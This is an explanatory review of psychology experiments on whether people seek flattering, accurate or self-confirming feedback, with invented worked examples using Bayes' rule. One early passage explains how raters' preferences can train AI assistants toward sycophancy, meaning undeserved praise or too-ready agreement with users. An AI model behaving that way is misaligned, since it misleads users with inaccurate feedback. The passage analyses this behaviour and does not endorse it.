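# Self-enhancement, self-assessment and self-verification: what people want from feedback about themselves, and what this predicts for ratings of AI answers

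## What are the three motives, and how can an experiment tell them apart?

Social psychologists distinguish three main motives that people may have when they receive or choose feedback about themselves. Self-enhancement is the wish to see oneself more favourably, or less unfavourably. Self-assessment is the wish for accurate knowledge of oneself, whether good or bad. Self-verification is the wish to have a firmly held self-view confirmed, even when it is negative. A self-view is a belief about oneself, either overall or on one attribute, such as intelligence. Many psychologists add a fourth motive, self-improvement, the wish to become better. Researchers have disagreed for decades about which motive is strongest, partly because the same behaviour can often serve more than one.

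A writer finishes a short story and asks a friend for an opinion. If she wants to enhance her view of herself, she hopes to hear that the story is good, or at least that its faults are small. *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?* (Kwang and Swann, 2010) traces this idea to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who asserted in 1937 that people have a vital need to view themselves positively. Self-enhancement usually covers both playing up one's strengths and playing down one's weaknesses.

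If the writer wants to assess herself, she cares less about the tone of the answer than about what she can learn from it. She will go to the friend who has rejected stories before rather than the one who likes everything. *Quantifying self-motives* (Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides, 2011) describes self-assessment as an impartial search for facts about oneself. A typical case it gives is people choosing a difficult task that can yield accurate information over an easy one that can yield only pleasant information.

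Self-verification is the least intuitive of the three. Suppose the writer has believed for years that she cannot write dialogue. If she wants that self-view confirmed, she would rather hear that her dialogue is bad than that it is good. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, give two reasons for wanting this. The first is that stable beliefs about ourselves make the social world more predictable, so an unexpected compliment can make us worry that we don't know ourselves after all. The second, practical reason is that people who think too highly of someone will expect too much, so an editor who admires the writer's dialogue may ask her for a play.

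Self-verification and self-assessment are easy to confuse, since a person with either motive could claim to want the truth. But feedback that satisfies a wish for verification only has to seem accurate to the person, by agreeing with what she already believes. The two motives also lead people to seek feedback about different attributes. Someone who wants to assess herself has most to learn about the attributes she is unsure of, whereas people try hardest to verify the self-views they are certain of. Swann and colleagues cite this last finding as evidence against the idea that people seek confirmation merely to reduce uncertainty.

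Gregg and colleagues had 96 students spend half an hour in pairs building a bridge out of newspaper and tape. They then offered each student several written summaries of their performance, each matched to a different motive, and asked how much the student wanted each one. The self-enhancement summary promised to describe how the student was an excellent problem-solver, the self-assessment summary to say honestly what type of problem-solver the student was, and the self-verification summary to confirm what the student already believed. Another summary, for self-improvement, was about the student's potential. The writer's friend could offer her similar choices: a list of the story's best passages, a frank verdict on her ability, or an assurance that she has judged her own prose correctly.

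If the writer puts her question to an AI assistant, her motives can also affect how the assistant is trained. Developers train such assistants partly on preference data, which are records of which of several AI answers a person preferred. In a common procedure, a rater (a paid annotator, or an ordinary user who clicks on the better of two answers) compares answers to the same request. A separate model learns from many comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers then adjust the assistant to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. The data usually don't include the reason for a choice, so an answer that raters liked because it was correct counts the same as one they liked because it was pleasant. If raters reward flattery, training on their choices can therefore produce sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when the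 facts do not warrant it. The kind of flattery depends on what raters want. Undeserved praise suits a writer who wants to feel good, but one who is sure that her dialogue is bad may prefer an assistant that agrees with her too readily.

### Why the test needs people with negative self-views

Suppose the friend praises the story and the writer is delighted. If she already thinks well of her prose, her delight is consistent with both self-enhancement and self-verification, because the praise flatters her and confirms what she believes. Criticism would be unwelcome under either motive, so it can't tell them apart either. The two motives conflict only in people with a negative self-view, who have to choose between praise and confirmation, and researchers can see which they choose. Kwang and Swann call studies with this design critical tests, and they pooled the ones they could find.

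This requirement rules out a lot of evidence. Kwang and Swann estimate that roughly 70% of the people in an unselected sample have positive self-views. If a study finds that such a sample likes praise but doesn't measure their self-views, it provides little evidence about why they like it. The motives also overlap in questionnaires. When Gregg and colleagues asked 426 students about their motives, those who more strongly wanted to hear good things about themselves also tended to want confirmation of their self-views (a correlation of 0.37). The researchers had expected this because most people see themselves positively, so confirmation is good news for them.

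The self-view must also concern the same attribute as the feedback. Kwang and Swann left out studies that measured people's overall self-esteem and then gave them feedback about one particular ability. Overall self-esteem can differ from how people see their particular attributes. Swann and colleagues surveyed 486 undergraduates, who rated themselves on intellect, sport, looks, art and music, and social skills. Of those with very low self-esteem, 80% credited themselves with at least one positive attribute, and 65% of those with very high self-esteem admitted to at least one negative one. A writer with low self-esteem may think highly of her dialogue, and praise of it would then verify her self-view.

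### The patterns in numbers

Suppose an experimenter praises half the writers in a study, criticizes the other half, and asks them all to rate the feedback from 1 to 7. In each condition, half the writers think well of their prose and half think badly of it. The invented ratings below show how they would rate the feedback if they wanted only enhancement, only verification, or both equally.

| Self-view | Feedback | Enhancement only | Verification only | Both equally |
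|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Praise | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Positive | Criticism | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative | Praise | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Negative | Criticism | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Self-enhancement appears as a main effect of valence (whether the feedback is favourable or unfavourable). A main effect is a difference that remains after averaging over everything else. In the enhancement column, praise averages 5 and criticism 3, and the gap of 2 points is the same for writers with positive and negative self-views. Self-verification appears as an interaction between valence and self-view, which means that the effect of praise depends on the writer's self-view. In the verification column, writers with a positive self-view rate praise 2 points above criticism, and writers with a negative self-view rate it 2 points below. Both kinds of feedback average 4 in that column, so there is no main effect of valence.

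The first two rows are identical in these two columns, so results from people with positive self-views alone can't separate enhancement from verification. Let E be the gap between praise and criticism that enhancement alone would produce, and V the gap that verification alone would produce in people with positive self-views. If the two effects add, the gap is E + V for people with positive self-views and E − V for people with negative self-views. The first group alone gives one equation with two unknowns. With both groups, E is half the sum of the two gaps and V is half their difference. In the last column the gaps are 4 and 0, so E and V are both 2.

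That column also shows that people can want verification without preferring criticism. The writers with a negative self-view are indifferent between praise and criticism there, and if E were slightly larger they would prefer praise, but less strongly than the other writers do. Kwang and Swann count this weaker preference as verification too, because they think what matters is whether feedback matches the self-view. Praise can be too favourable to match even a positive self-view, and they cite a study of couples in which people with positive self-views were less intimate with spouses who rated them extremely favourably.

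If the experimenter doesn't measure self-views and 70% of the writers think well of their prose, the verification column reduces to an average of 4.4 for praise (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3) and 3.6 for criticism. The experimenter would report a preference for praise and might well attribute it to self-enhancement, even though the example assumes that none of these writers wants to be flattered.

Swann and colleagues found little evidence in the literature for the compensatory version of self-enhancement that some theorists have proposed, in which people with negative self-views crave praise more than others do because they get so little of it. This pattern would reverse the interaction and make V negative.

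Self-assessment has no column in the table because the table varies only whether the feedback is positive or negative. To detect it, an experimenter has to vary diagnosticity, which is how well a test or question separates people who have an attribute from people who do not. "Did you enjoy my story?" is not very diagnostic, since a kind friend will say yes to almost anyone. Asking an editor to rank the story against nine others, with the names removed, is more diagnostic. A person who wants to assess herself will prefer the more diagnostic option whether she expects good news or bad. If she prefers it only when she expects to do well, self-enhancement explains the choice equally well.

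### What the experimenter measures

The invented writers gave a single rating, but real experiments record several reactions, and which motive appears strongest depends on which reaction the researcher looks at. The most common are mood after the feedback, the perceived accuracy of the feedback, liking for the person who gave it, and the choice of what feedback to receive or who gives it. Swann, Griffin and colleagues (1987), in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire*, proposed that feelings about feedback follow self-enhancement, while beliefs about it follow the wish for consistency with one's self-view. Jussim, Yen and Aiello (1995), in *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback*, made a similar prediction for 172 people who had taken an anagram test. They also predicted that people's judgements of their own performance, and their expectations for the next test,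 would reflect a concern with accuracy as well as consistency. The results generally supported their predictions.

All three patterns appear in one experiment. Dauenheimer, Stahlberg and colleagues (2002), in *Self-Enhancement, Self-Verification, or Self-Assessment?*, asked 144 volunteers at the University of Mannheim how assertive they were and then gave them a sham assertiveness test. The researchers invented the results, telling half of the volunteers that they were in the top 15% of the population and half that they were in the bottom 30%.

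Mood followed the pattern that self-enhancement predicts. On a scale that subtracts negative from positive feelings, people with the good result averaged 1.90 and people with the bad result averaged 0.45. The gap was about 1.3 points for those who considered themselves assertive and about 1.6 for those who did not. The compensatory version of self-enhancement predicts a larger gap in the second group, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

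Ratings of perceived accuracy resembled the invented case with a mixture of two equal motives. People who thought themselves assertive rated the good result 5.78 out of 7 for accuracy and the bad result 2.02. People who thought themselves unassertive rated the two results almost equally, at 3.78 and 3.93. The gaps are 3.76 and −0.15, which makes E about 1.8 and V about 2.0. This balance appears only in the average, because the unassertive participants differed in which result they found more accurate, depending on whether they thought assertiveness can be changed.

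To measure choice, Dauenheimer and colleagues offered participants a second test in two forms. One was fully validated and gave immediate, diagnostic feedback, while the other was new and gave none. Participants preferred the form with feedback (5.34 versus 4.59 out of 7), and their preference did not depend on whether their first result had agreed with their self-view. The researchers interpreted this as self-assessment. This is a fairly weak test of that motive because it compares some feedback with none, and people might prefer a validated test for other reasons.

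Even two measures of choice can suggest different motives in the same people. In their 1989 paper, Swann and colleagues told women students that a computer had analysed their personalities and that there was time to see only part of the analysis. Each woman ranked five attributes by how much she wanted to hear about them. Half put their best attribute first and 55% put their worst one last, as expected if people want good news. Each woman also chose two questions about every attribute from a set of six. Three were favourable, inviting praise ("What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?"), and three were unfavourable, inviting criticism ("In the area of sports, what is this person's largest problem?"). On average, the women chose 1.30 favourable and 0.70 unfavourable questions about their best attribute, but 0.75 favourable and 1.25 unfavourable questions about their worst.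 A researcher would have reported self-enhancement from the rankings alone but self-verification from the questions alone.

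## Do people choose tests that tell them the truth about their abilities?

Dauenheimer and colleagues gave people a choice between some feedback and none. A better test of self-assessment is to offer people tests that all give feedback but differ in how much it would reveal. The social psychologist Yaacov Trope began running such experiments in the 1970s. He theorized that people choose tasks to reduce their uncertainty about their abilities.

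*Self-evaluation of abilities* (Fukada and Koshi, 1988), a review in Japanese, lists the theory's predictions. People should prefer the more diagnostic of two tests. As long as their self-esteem is not under threat, they should do so whether the test would reveal high or low ability. They should also choose a test of an ability they are unsure of over a test of one they are sure of.

### How much a test can reveal

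Suppose the writer thinks it equally likely that she is an able writer and that she is not, and she sends her story to a magazine to find out. The magazine accepts stories from 80% of able writers and 20% of less able ones. Let p be her initial belief that she is able (here 0.5), a the acceptance rate for able writers and b the rate for less able writers. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives her new belief:

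- After acceptance: p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)
- After rejection: p × (1 − a) / (p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × (1 − b))

Acceptance moves her belief to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and rejection moves it to 0.2.

The same rule is simpler when written as odds, which are the chance she is able divided by the chance she is not. Her new odds are her old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is a / b after acceptance and (1 − a) / (1 − b) after rejection. Her odds start at 1, so acceptance makes them 4 and rejection makes them 1/4. If a and b were equal, both ratios would be 1 and she would learn nothing from either answer, however hard it was to get into the magazine.

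A more lenient magazine accepts 90% of able writers and 70% of less able ones. Acceptance raises her belief that she is able from 0.5 to only about 0.56, while rejection lowers it to 0.25. She would learn more from a rejection, but it is unlikely. To compare magazines before she submits, she has to weight each possible change in her belief by its probability. With the lenient magazine, she has an 80% chance of revising her belief by about 0.06 and a 20% chance of revising it by 0.25, so the expected revision is 0.10. For the 80/20 magazine it is 0.30. In general, the expected revision is 2 × p × (1 − p) × |a − b|, where p is her initial belief and a and b are the acceptance rates for able and less able writers. For a given initial belief, it therefore depends only on the gap between the two rates.

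Uncertainty should also matter, because the factor p × (1 − p) in the formula is largest when p is 0.5. If the writer were already 90% sure of her ability, the 80/20 magazine would move her belief by only about 0.11 on average.

Trope and Miriam Bassok used a slightly different measure in 1982, which Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, adopt for the diagnosticity of a question. It is the expected likelihood ratio: the average of the ratios for the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, after inverting any ratio below 1 so that evidence in either direction counts equally. The two measures rank these four magazines in the same order:

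| Acceptance rates (able / less able) | Belief after acceptance | Belief after rejection | Expected revision | Expected likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 4.0 |
| 90% / 70% | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 50% / 10% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 90% / 50% | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 2.8 |

The 50/10 magazine is prestigious. It rejects half of the able writers, so a rejection is only weak evidence that a writer lacks talent, but an acceptance is strong evidence that she has it. At the 90/50 magazine, an acceptance is weak evidence of talent and a rejection is strong evidence against it. A writer who only wants to assess herself should prefer the 80/20 magazine, which is the most informative, and be indifferent between the other two, which are equally informative. A writer who wants to enhance her self-view should prefer the 50/10 magazine, because it offers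 the largest possible gain and the smallest loss.

But the prestigious magazine will reject her 70% of the time, and the small losses cancel the large gain (0.3 × 0.83 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.5). Someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect any test to improve her opinion of herself on average. So the prestigious magazine is attractive to a self-enhancer only if she minds one large drop in her opinion of herself more than several small ones, or if she overestimates her chance of getting in.

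### Trope's experiments

Before Trope, a leading account held that people choose tasks for pride rather than information. The psychologist John Atkinson reported in 1957 that people who want success more than they fear failure choose tasks with a 50% chance of success. Success at an easy task brings little pride and success at a very hard one is unlikely, so expected pride is greatest for tasks of medium difficulty.

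Ordinary tests can't easily distinguish this account from Trope's, because tests of middling difficulty can also be the most diagnostic. If half of all people are able, a test that 50% of people pass could separate the able from the less able perfectly, but if 90% pass, at least 80% of the less able must be among them.

In *Difficulty and diagnosticity as determinants of choice among tasks*, Trope and Brickman (1975) varied a test's difficulty separately from its diagnosticity (how much it reveals about ability) in an experiment with 120 male undergraduates. They described a test of "integrative orientation", supposedly an ability to derive new information from known facts, which standard intelligence tests can't measure. The test had three sets of 16 problems, with stated success rates of 70%, 50% and 30%. For each set, the students saw separate success rates for people with high and low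 ability. If both groups solved 70% of the problems, for example, a student would learn nothing about his ability from that set. The students said how many problems they wanted from each set, and which set they would choose if they had to complete one.

Participants favoured the set of medium difficulty when it was the diagnostic one, but switched to the easy and hard sets when those were more diagnostic. If they had been maximizing expected pride, they would have chosen the medium set both times.

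This leaves open whether people still want a diagnostic test when it could expose low ability. In 1979 Trope pointed out that good and bad scores on the same test can differ in how much they reveal about ability. Both may be revealing, as with the 80/20 magazine, or only the good scores, only the bad scores, or neither. A self-assessor should rank the test where both are revealing first, the two tests where only one is revealing equal second, and the uninformative test last.

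Trope tested this in 1980 with a game of hand-eye coordination. Players used a handle to catch a target on a screen, and their score was how long they held it in two minutes. He told the students the study was about consumers' attitudes to games. Each student saw nine versions of the game, with diagrams of the highest and lowest scores that skilled and unskilled players get. A score where the two ranges overlapped did little to show whether a player was skilled. The nine versions combined three levels of overlap at the top of the ranges with three levels at the bottom.

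Fukada and Koshi report that the students wanted to play a version more when its high scores were more diagnostic, and also when its low scores were more diagnostic. Self-enhancement does not easily explain the preference for diagnostic low scores, because a student who wanted only good news should have avoided versions in which a low score would reveal low ability.

Trope and Ben-Yair (1982) varied how sure cadets at an officers' school were of their abilities. They told the cadets that their instructors would not see the results. Each cadet solved 18 problems on analytic ability and 18 on mental flexibility, which the researchers described as unrelated, and then received invented results. To make a cadet sure of an ability, the researchers said that 15 or 16 answers indicated medium ability, one or two low ability, and one or two high ability. To make a cadet unsure, they spread the answers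 almost evenly over the three levels. The average was medium either way, so neither result was more flattering.

In another room, a different experimenter asked the cadets to choose 20 more problems from two similar tests. The less sure a cadet was of an ability, the more problems he chose on it. When they could take only one test, cadets also tended to choose the one for the ability they were less sure of. This looks like the reverse of self-verification, though the cadets' views of these abilities came from a single test and were hardly firm.

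All of these experiments gave people much of the information they needed to compare the tests, which makes a large difference to what people choose. Doherty and colleagues reviewed studies in which people chose what to find out about a person, a patient or an imaginary creature. People usually asked the most diagnostic questions when they could see how common a feature was in each of two groups, but often did not when they had to look for those figures themselves.

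In one of these studies, Kern and Doherty (1982) told 65 advanced medical students about a patient with a rash who had one of two fictitious diseases. The students learned that 84% of people with one disease get a rash, and could uncover one more figure before making a diagnosis. They needed the percentage of people with the other disease who get a rash, because they couldn't calculate the likelihood ratio without it. Only 11 students chose that figure on both problems they attempted.

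A writer choosing a magazine to submit to is often in the same position. She may know that it publishes many good writers but not how many bad ones. So if she picks a magazine that is an uninformative test of her ability, that is only weak evidence that she doesn't care about the truth.

### When the result matters

Fukada and Koshi point out that the tasks in Trope's 1975 and 1980 experiments had little to do with the students' self-esteem, and that the students did not expect to carry them out. The students had little to lose by asking for the truth about an ability they had never heard of. The psychologist Michael Strube and several colleagues therefore made the results matter more to participants.

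Strube and Roemmele (1985), in *Self-Enhancement, Self-Assessment, and Self-Evaluative Task Choice*, offered people four forms of a test of cognitive abilities. One form was highly diagnostic of ability if people succeeded, one if they failed, one in both cases, and one in neither. The researchers also classified participants by self-esteem and by their tendency to use self-protective strategies. They expected only people with low self-esteem and a strong self-protective tendency to choose the flattering form, which was highly diagnostic only if they succeeded.

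That group did prefer the flattering form. People without self-protective habits preferred the most informative form, on which both success and failure were revealing, even if their self-esteem was low. The prediction failed for people with high self-esteem and self-protective habits, who showed no clear preference between that form and the flattering one.

Strube and colleagues (1986) made the choice more realistic by telling students that they would take the test afterwards. The test again measured general cognitive ability, and the students again preferred tests on which success was more diagnostic and tests on which failure was more diagnostic. They most liked tests on which both were more diagnostic.

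There were some signs of self-enhancement too. Students chose easier tests when success was highly diagnostic than when it was not, perhaps because they wanted a good chance of an impressive success. Some students also chose a test that would hide low ability. About half of them believed the test was diagnostic, so they may have wanted the truth and misjudged how to get it. The rest saw that it was not diagnostic, so they were more likely protecting themselves. Fukada and Koshi conclude that self-assessment predicted the choices better than self-enhancement overall, even with self-esteem at stake, but that individuals differ.

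In *自己能力診断が可能な課題の選好を規定する要因* ("What determines preferences for tasks that can diagnose one's ability"), Numazaki (1991) found similar differences among Japanese students. The study also varied separately how diagnostic success and failure were. Students who were certain of their self-esteem liked a task more when either was more diagnostic. Students who were uncertain of their self-esteem did not like a task more when failure was more diagnostic. When failure was highly diagnostic, students with high self-esteem liked the task more than students with low self-esteem did.

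The apparent conflict with the cadet results may arise because the studies looked at different kinds of uncertainty. The cadets wanted more information about one unfamiliar skill they were unsure of, while Numazaki measured uncertainty about self-esteem. A person may be curious about a skill she can't yet judge and still avoid bad news when she is unsure of her opinion of herself as a whole.

People can also avoid the truth by spoiling a test they have to take. In an experiment by Berglas and Jones (1978), students worked on intellectual problems and were all told that they had scored highly. The score matched some students' own sense of how they had done, but others had found the problems too hard to feel confident, so their score seemed like luck. Before a second test, each student chose between a drug said to improve performance and one said to impair it. Students who could not account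 for their success were more likely to choose the impairing drug.

Psychologists call this self-handicapping. Suppose that 80% of able and 20% of less able people would normally pass the second test, and that the drug cuts these rates to 50% and 10%. By Bayes' rule, the drug turns a test that was informative either way into the flattering kind, where failure is only weak evidence of low ability and success is even stronger evidence of high ability than before.

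It is less clear whether he is protecting his view of himself or his reputation. Berglas and Jones found the effect whether or not the experimenter would learn the second score. Kolditz and Arkin (1982) made privacy more convincing by having students post their answers in a sealed envelope, and found that students chose the impairing drug most often when the experimenter would see both their choice and their score. This suggests that students were protecting their reputation at least as much as their view of themselves.

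Avoidance can also be specific to one kind of feedback. In *Choosing to Enter or Avoid Diagnostic Social Situations* (2009), students in a methods class could form their own working groups or let the teacher assign them. Chronically avoidant students preferred assignment, which would not reveal who wanted to work with them, while other students did not. In another study in the paper, chronically avoidant people again preferred social options that would reveal nothing about how others evaluated them, but they showed no general preference for undiagnostic situations.

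### Love of truth or confidence of doing well?

The psychologist Jonathon Brown argued in 1990 that people care little about accuracy when they evaluate their abilities. In *Truth and Consequences*, Brown and Dutton (1995) rejected the common assumptions that accurate self-knowledge is necessary, that people seek it and that most people have it.

A good deal of evidence supports the self-enhancement view. Gregg, Sedikides and Gebauer (2011), in *Dynamics of Identity*, list some of it: most people rate themselves above average on many desirable traits, forget unfavourable predictions about themselves more readily than favourable ones, and are more likely to doubt and check information that threatens them. Sedikides (1993) also found that people reflecting on their central traits chose more diagnostic questions about the good ones than about the bad ones.

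Biased interpretation is a particular problem for Trope's argument, because people can choose a diagnostic test and then reject its result. Sicoly and Ross (1977) told people they had succeeded or failed on a test of social sensitivity, though the results were invented, and then showed them an observer's opinion of how responsible they were for the result. People judged the observer more accurate when he gave them more credit for success, or less blame for failure, than they had given themselves. Someone who can explain away failure in this way has less to fear from a diagnostic test, and may choose one mainly in the hope of succeeding.

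Trope replied, in a 1983 paper that Fukada and Koshi summarize, that accurate self-knowledge may lower self-esteem in the short term but protects it later, because people who know their abilities can take up activities they will do well in and choose tasks at the right level. Fukada and Koshi conclude that self-assessment comes first and supplies the knowledge people need for self-enhancement. This would help explain why people want accurate information, but it also means they may want it for the sake of their self-esteem. *Self-assessment of ability and expectation of self-enhancement* (Koshi, 1996) provides some evidence for the connection. The 77 undergraduates in the study chose highly diagnostic tasks most often whether or not they wanted the ability being tested, but their preference was stronger for abilities they wanted and thought they could acquire.

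Koshi's students said their reason was the need for accurate self-knowledge, but people don't always know their motives. A confident person could choose the same tests in the hope of good news. Suppose the writer thinks there is an even chance that she is able but feels 80% sure that the 80/20 magazine will take her story. These beliefs are inconsistent, since an even chance of being able implies an even chance of acceptance, but a hopeful person might well hold both. She then expects her belief in her ability to end up at 0.68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Even certain acceptance by the lenient 90/70 magazine would raise it only to 0.56. She will choose the more diagnostic magazine because she expects good news from it, and Trope and Brickman's experiment could not distinguish her from a writer who wants the truth.

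The experiments that varied the diagnosticity of failure separately are harder to explain in this way. Trope's students in 1980, Strube's in 1986, and those of Numazaki's students who were certain of their self-esteem all preferred tests on which failure would reveal more. A person who is certain of passing has no reason to care what failure would reveal, and a person who has doubts and wants to feel good should want it to reveal as little as possible. Confidence can therefore explain why someone would tolerate a test on which failure is revealing, but not why they would prefer it for that reason.

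Confidence probably still plays some part, since the students with high self-esteem in Numazaki's study were keener on diagnostic failures. The best evidence that it is not the whole explanation is that people with low self-esteem and no self-protective habits in Strube and Roemmele's experiment still chose the most informative test. Even they may have expected to do well, since most people with very low self-esteem think they have at least one strength, and for some of them it may have been intellect. A more direct experiment would ask people to predict their scores before choosing a test, and see which test those who expect to fail choose.

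## What do people ask themselves when they reflect alone?

Trope offered people tests that they would not score themselves. People reflecting alone choose the questions and supply the answers, so they have more freedom to reach the conclusions they want. The social psychologist Constantine Sedikides studied this situation in six experiments, reported in *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process* (1993). He had people consider whether they had various personality traits by asking themselves questions. He used their choice of questions and their answers as evidence of which motive was at work.

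Each trait was either positive or negative, and either central or peripheral. Central traits matter a great deal to how people see themselves, and people are usually fairly sure whether they have them. They care less about peripheral traits and are less sure whether they have them.

Sedikides distinguished the questions by their diagnosticity and by their confirmation value, or how far they confirmed that a person had the trait. Suppose the writer wonders whether she is kind, and starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she is. The invented figures below use Bayes' rule, as before, to show what she could learn from four questions.

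| Question | Kind people who say yes | Unkind people who say yes | Belief that she is kind after a yes | Belief that she is kind after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do I help strangers when it costs me time? | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Do I thank shop assistants? | 95% | 85% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Do I enjoy other writers' failures? | 20% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Do I forget my friends' birthdays? | 60% | 70% | 0.46 | 0.57 |

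The questions about strangers and about other writers' failures are equally diagnostic, because kind and unkind people differ by 60 percentage points on both. But a yes to the question about strangers confirms kindness, while a yes to the one about failures confirms unkindness. The questions about shop assistants and birthdays are much less diagnostic, because the two groups differ by only 10 points.

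If the writer wants to assess herself, we would expect her to ask about strangers when considering whether she is kind, and about other writers' failures when considering whether she is unkind. If she wants to enhance her self-view, we would still expect her to ask about strangers, hoping to say yes, but to ask about birthdays when considering whether she is unkind, because a yes would do her little damage. We would also expect her to say yes more often to questions about good traits than bad ones.

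Sedikides defined self-verification as the pursuit of highly certain self-knowledge. This implies that people should ask themselves more about central traits than peripheral ones, whether the traits are good or bad. Self-assessment implies that they should ask more about peripheral traits, since they are less sure of those.

The writer has to wait for a magazine's decision, but when she reflects alone, she can often guess the answer before she chooses a question. She can then ask a searching question when she expects to like the answer and a vague one when she doesn't.

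### What Sedikides found

People chose more diagnostic questions about their central positive traits than about their central negative ones. They also answered yes more often to questions about central positive traits. Both results fit self-enhancement, which Sedikides judged the most powerful of the three motives. Self-verification came second, because people chose more questions about central traits than about peripheral ones, and self-assessment came last.

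The result about diagnosticity is strong evidence that people were not trying only to learn the truth about themselves. Kindness and unkindness are opposites, so a question that separates kind people from unkind people is equally useful for answering "Am I kind?" and "Am I unkind?" Someone who wanted only the truth should be equally likely to choose it in either case. People probably didn't just fail to recognise diagnostic questions, as the medical students in Kern and Doherty's study did, because that failure should have affected good and bad traits alike.

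The case for ranking verification above assessment is weaker. People may ask themselves about central traits because those traits matter more to them, and someone who wants the truth could reasonably do the same. The writer is less sure about her punctuality than her kindness, but she might still spend the evening thinking about her kindness because being wrong about it would be worse.

### Did the experiments test self-verification at all?

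Kwang and Swann complain that prominent reviewers have cited this one article by Sedikides as the definitive evidence that self-enhancement is the dominant motive. Five of its six experiments did not measure participants' lasting self-views, so they could not distinguish self-enhancement from self-verification. Sedikides conceded in the article that an adequate test of self-verification would have to put people's existing self-views, including negative ones, at stake.

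One experiment did measure self-views. Kwang and Swann report its effect sizes as correlations of 0.50 for self-enhancement and 0.46 for self-verification. This difference is so small that an experiment would need about 2,800 participants for it to be statistically significant, by a standard approximation for comparing two independent correlations.

The way psychologists select central traits makes the problem worse. In a later study of introspection, *The Why's the Limit* (2007), Sedikides, Robert Horton and Aiden Gregg first had 65 students rate 24 adjectives for how well each described them, how positive it was, and how important it was to have or not to have. The central positive traits were honest, kind and trustworthy, and the central negative traits were dishonest, unkind and untrustworthy. The negative traits were among the adjectives that students thought described them least.

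A central negative trait in this sense is one that people are confident they don't have. When someone who is sure she is kind answers no to a question about unkindness, she enhances her self-view and verifies it at the same time. Students in the 2007 study who had not been introspecting rated themselves at an average of 13.09 out of 15 on the positive traits, with a standard deviation of just under 1, so hardly any of them can have placed themselves below the middle of the scale. In a sample like this, praise and confirmation conflict for almost nobody, so the students' yes and no answers could not show which of the two they wanted.

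Sedikides can still defend the comparison with self-assessment, which depends on how diagnostic the chosen questions were. People who wanted accurate knowledge should have asked equally diagnostic questions about good and bad traits, whatever they already believed about themselves. Self-verification doesn't obviously explain why they asked less diagnostic questions about bad traits either. Someone who is sure she isn't unkind could confirm this most convincingly by asking herself a searching question about unkindness and answering no. If she avoids the question, she is probably protecting herself from an unpleasant possibility. The criticism therefore undermines the claim that enhancement is stronger than verification much more than the claim that it is stronger than assessment.

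Other experiments from the same year did look at people with negative self-views. Hixon and Swann (1993), in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit?*, found that people given a chance to reflect were especially inclined to rate feedback as descriptive of them when it confirmed their self-views. In one experiment, students with low self-esteem considered how sociable, likeable and interesting they were. They also judged two evaluations of themselves, supposedly by graduate students, and rated the critical one as more accurate than the flattering one.

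These students did not reach the most flattering conclusion available when they reflected. But they were judging which evaluation was accurate, not which one they wanted to hear, and they may have been right. In another of the experiments, the self-ratings of people who had reflected matched their friends' opinions of them. So reflection may have helped people see themselves accurately, rather than just defend what they already thought.

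### Describing a trait and explaining it

The students with low self-esteem had asked themselves what they were like. Sedikides and colleagues suspected that people would reach different conclusions if they asked themselves why they were that way. The researchers call these descriptive and explanatory introspection. In earlier research, thinking about what one is like tended to strengthen existing beliefs, while listing reasons for an attitude tended to unsettle it.

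In the first experiment, 88 students at the University of North Carolina either wrote down reasons why they might or might not have each of three traits, or listed uses for a spoon, a brick and a briefcase. The traits were all positive for half the students and all negative for the other half. All the students then rated how well each trait described them.

| Activity | Positive traits (out of 15) | Negative traits (out of 15) | Gap |
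|---|---|---|---|
| Listing uses for objects | 13.09 | 3.03 | 10.06 |
| Writing reasons for having or lacking the trait | 12.20 | 3.68 | 8.52 |

Writing reasons narrowed the gap by about 15%. The fall in ratings of positive traits was statistically significant, while the rise in ratings of negative traits narrowly missed significance. The students still thought very well of themselves. They labelled 73% of their reasons about positive traits as confirming that they had the trait, against 38% of those about negative traits. Nearly all the reasons were memories of particular events or habits, such as having lied to one's parents about a night out.

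In a second experiment, the researchers compared explaining with describing, and gave everyone three minutes per trait so that differences in thinking time could not account for the result. They also varied whether the 160 students thought about themselves or an acquaintance, and whether they wrote their thoughts down. Only students who wrote explanations about themselves rated themselves less favourably, at 10.80 on the positive traits and 5.79 on the negative ones; those who asked themselves "why" silently did not.

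This suggests that ordinary private reflection, which people mostly do without writing, would rarely have the same effect. The researchers suggest that writing makes a passing thought more concrete and commits people to what they have written. The finding about writing needs some caution, though, because the study split the students into 16 groups of only ten, and the researchers had no separate check that the silent group had done the task properly.

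The third experiment was designed to find the mechanism. Fifty-one students rated themselves on the positive traits, then either wrote explanations, wrote descriptions or listed uses for objects. They then reported how certain they were of their earlier ratings and rated themselves again. Those who had written explanations were less certain (12.03 out of 15, against 13.03 after descriptions and 13.49 after listing uses). They also gave themselves lower final ratings, and their lower certainty statistically accounted for this difference. They were almost as certain of their new ratings as the other students were of theirs.

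Sedikides and colleagues conclude that explanatory introspection curbs self-enhancement by making people less sure of themselves. But doubt could move any extreme self-rating towards the middle of the scale, and these students had started near the favourable end. Someone who was sure she was unkind might think better of herself after writing down reasons why she might not be. In that case, introspection would have weakened self-verification rather than self-enhancement. The experiments could not detect this because so few of the students saw themselves negatively on these traits. They also did not compare the self-ratings with anyone else's opinion, so they don't show whether the humbler students had become more accurate.

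### Asking people what they want to hear

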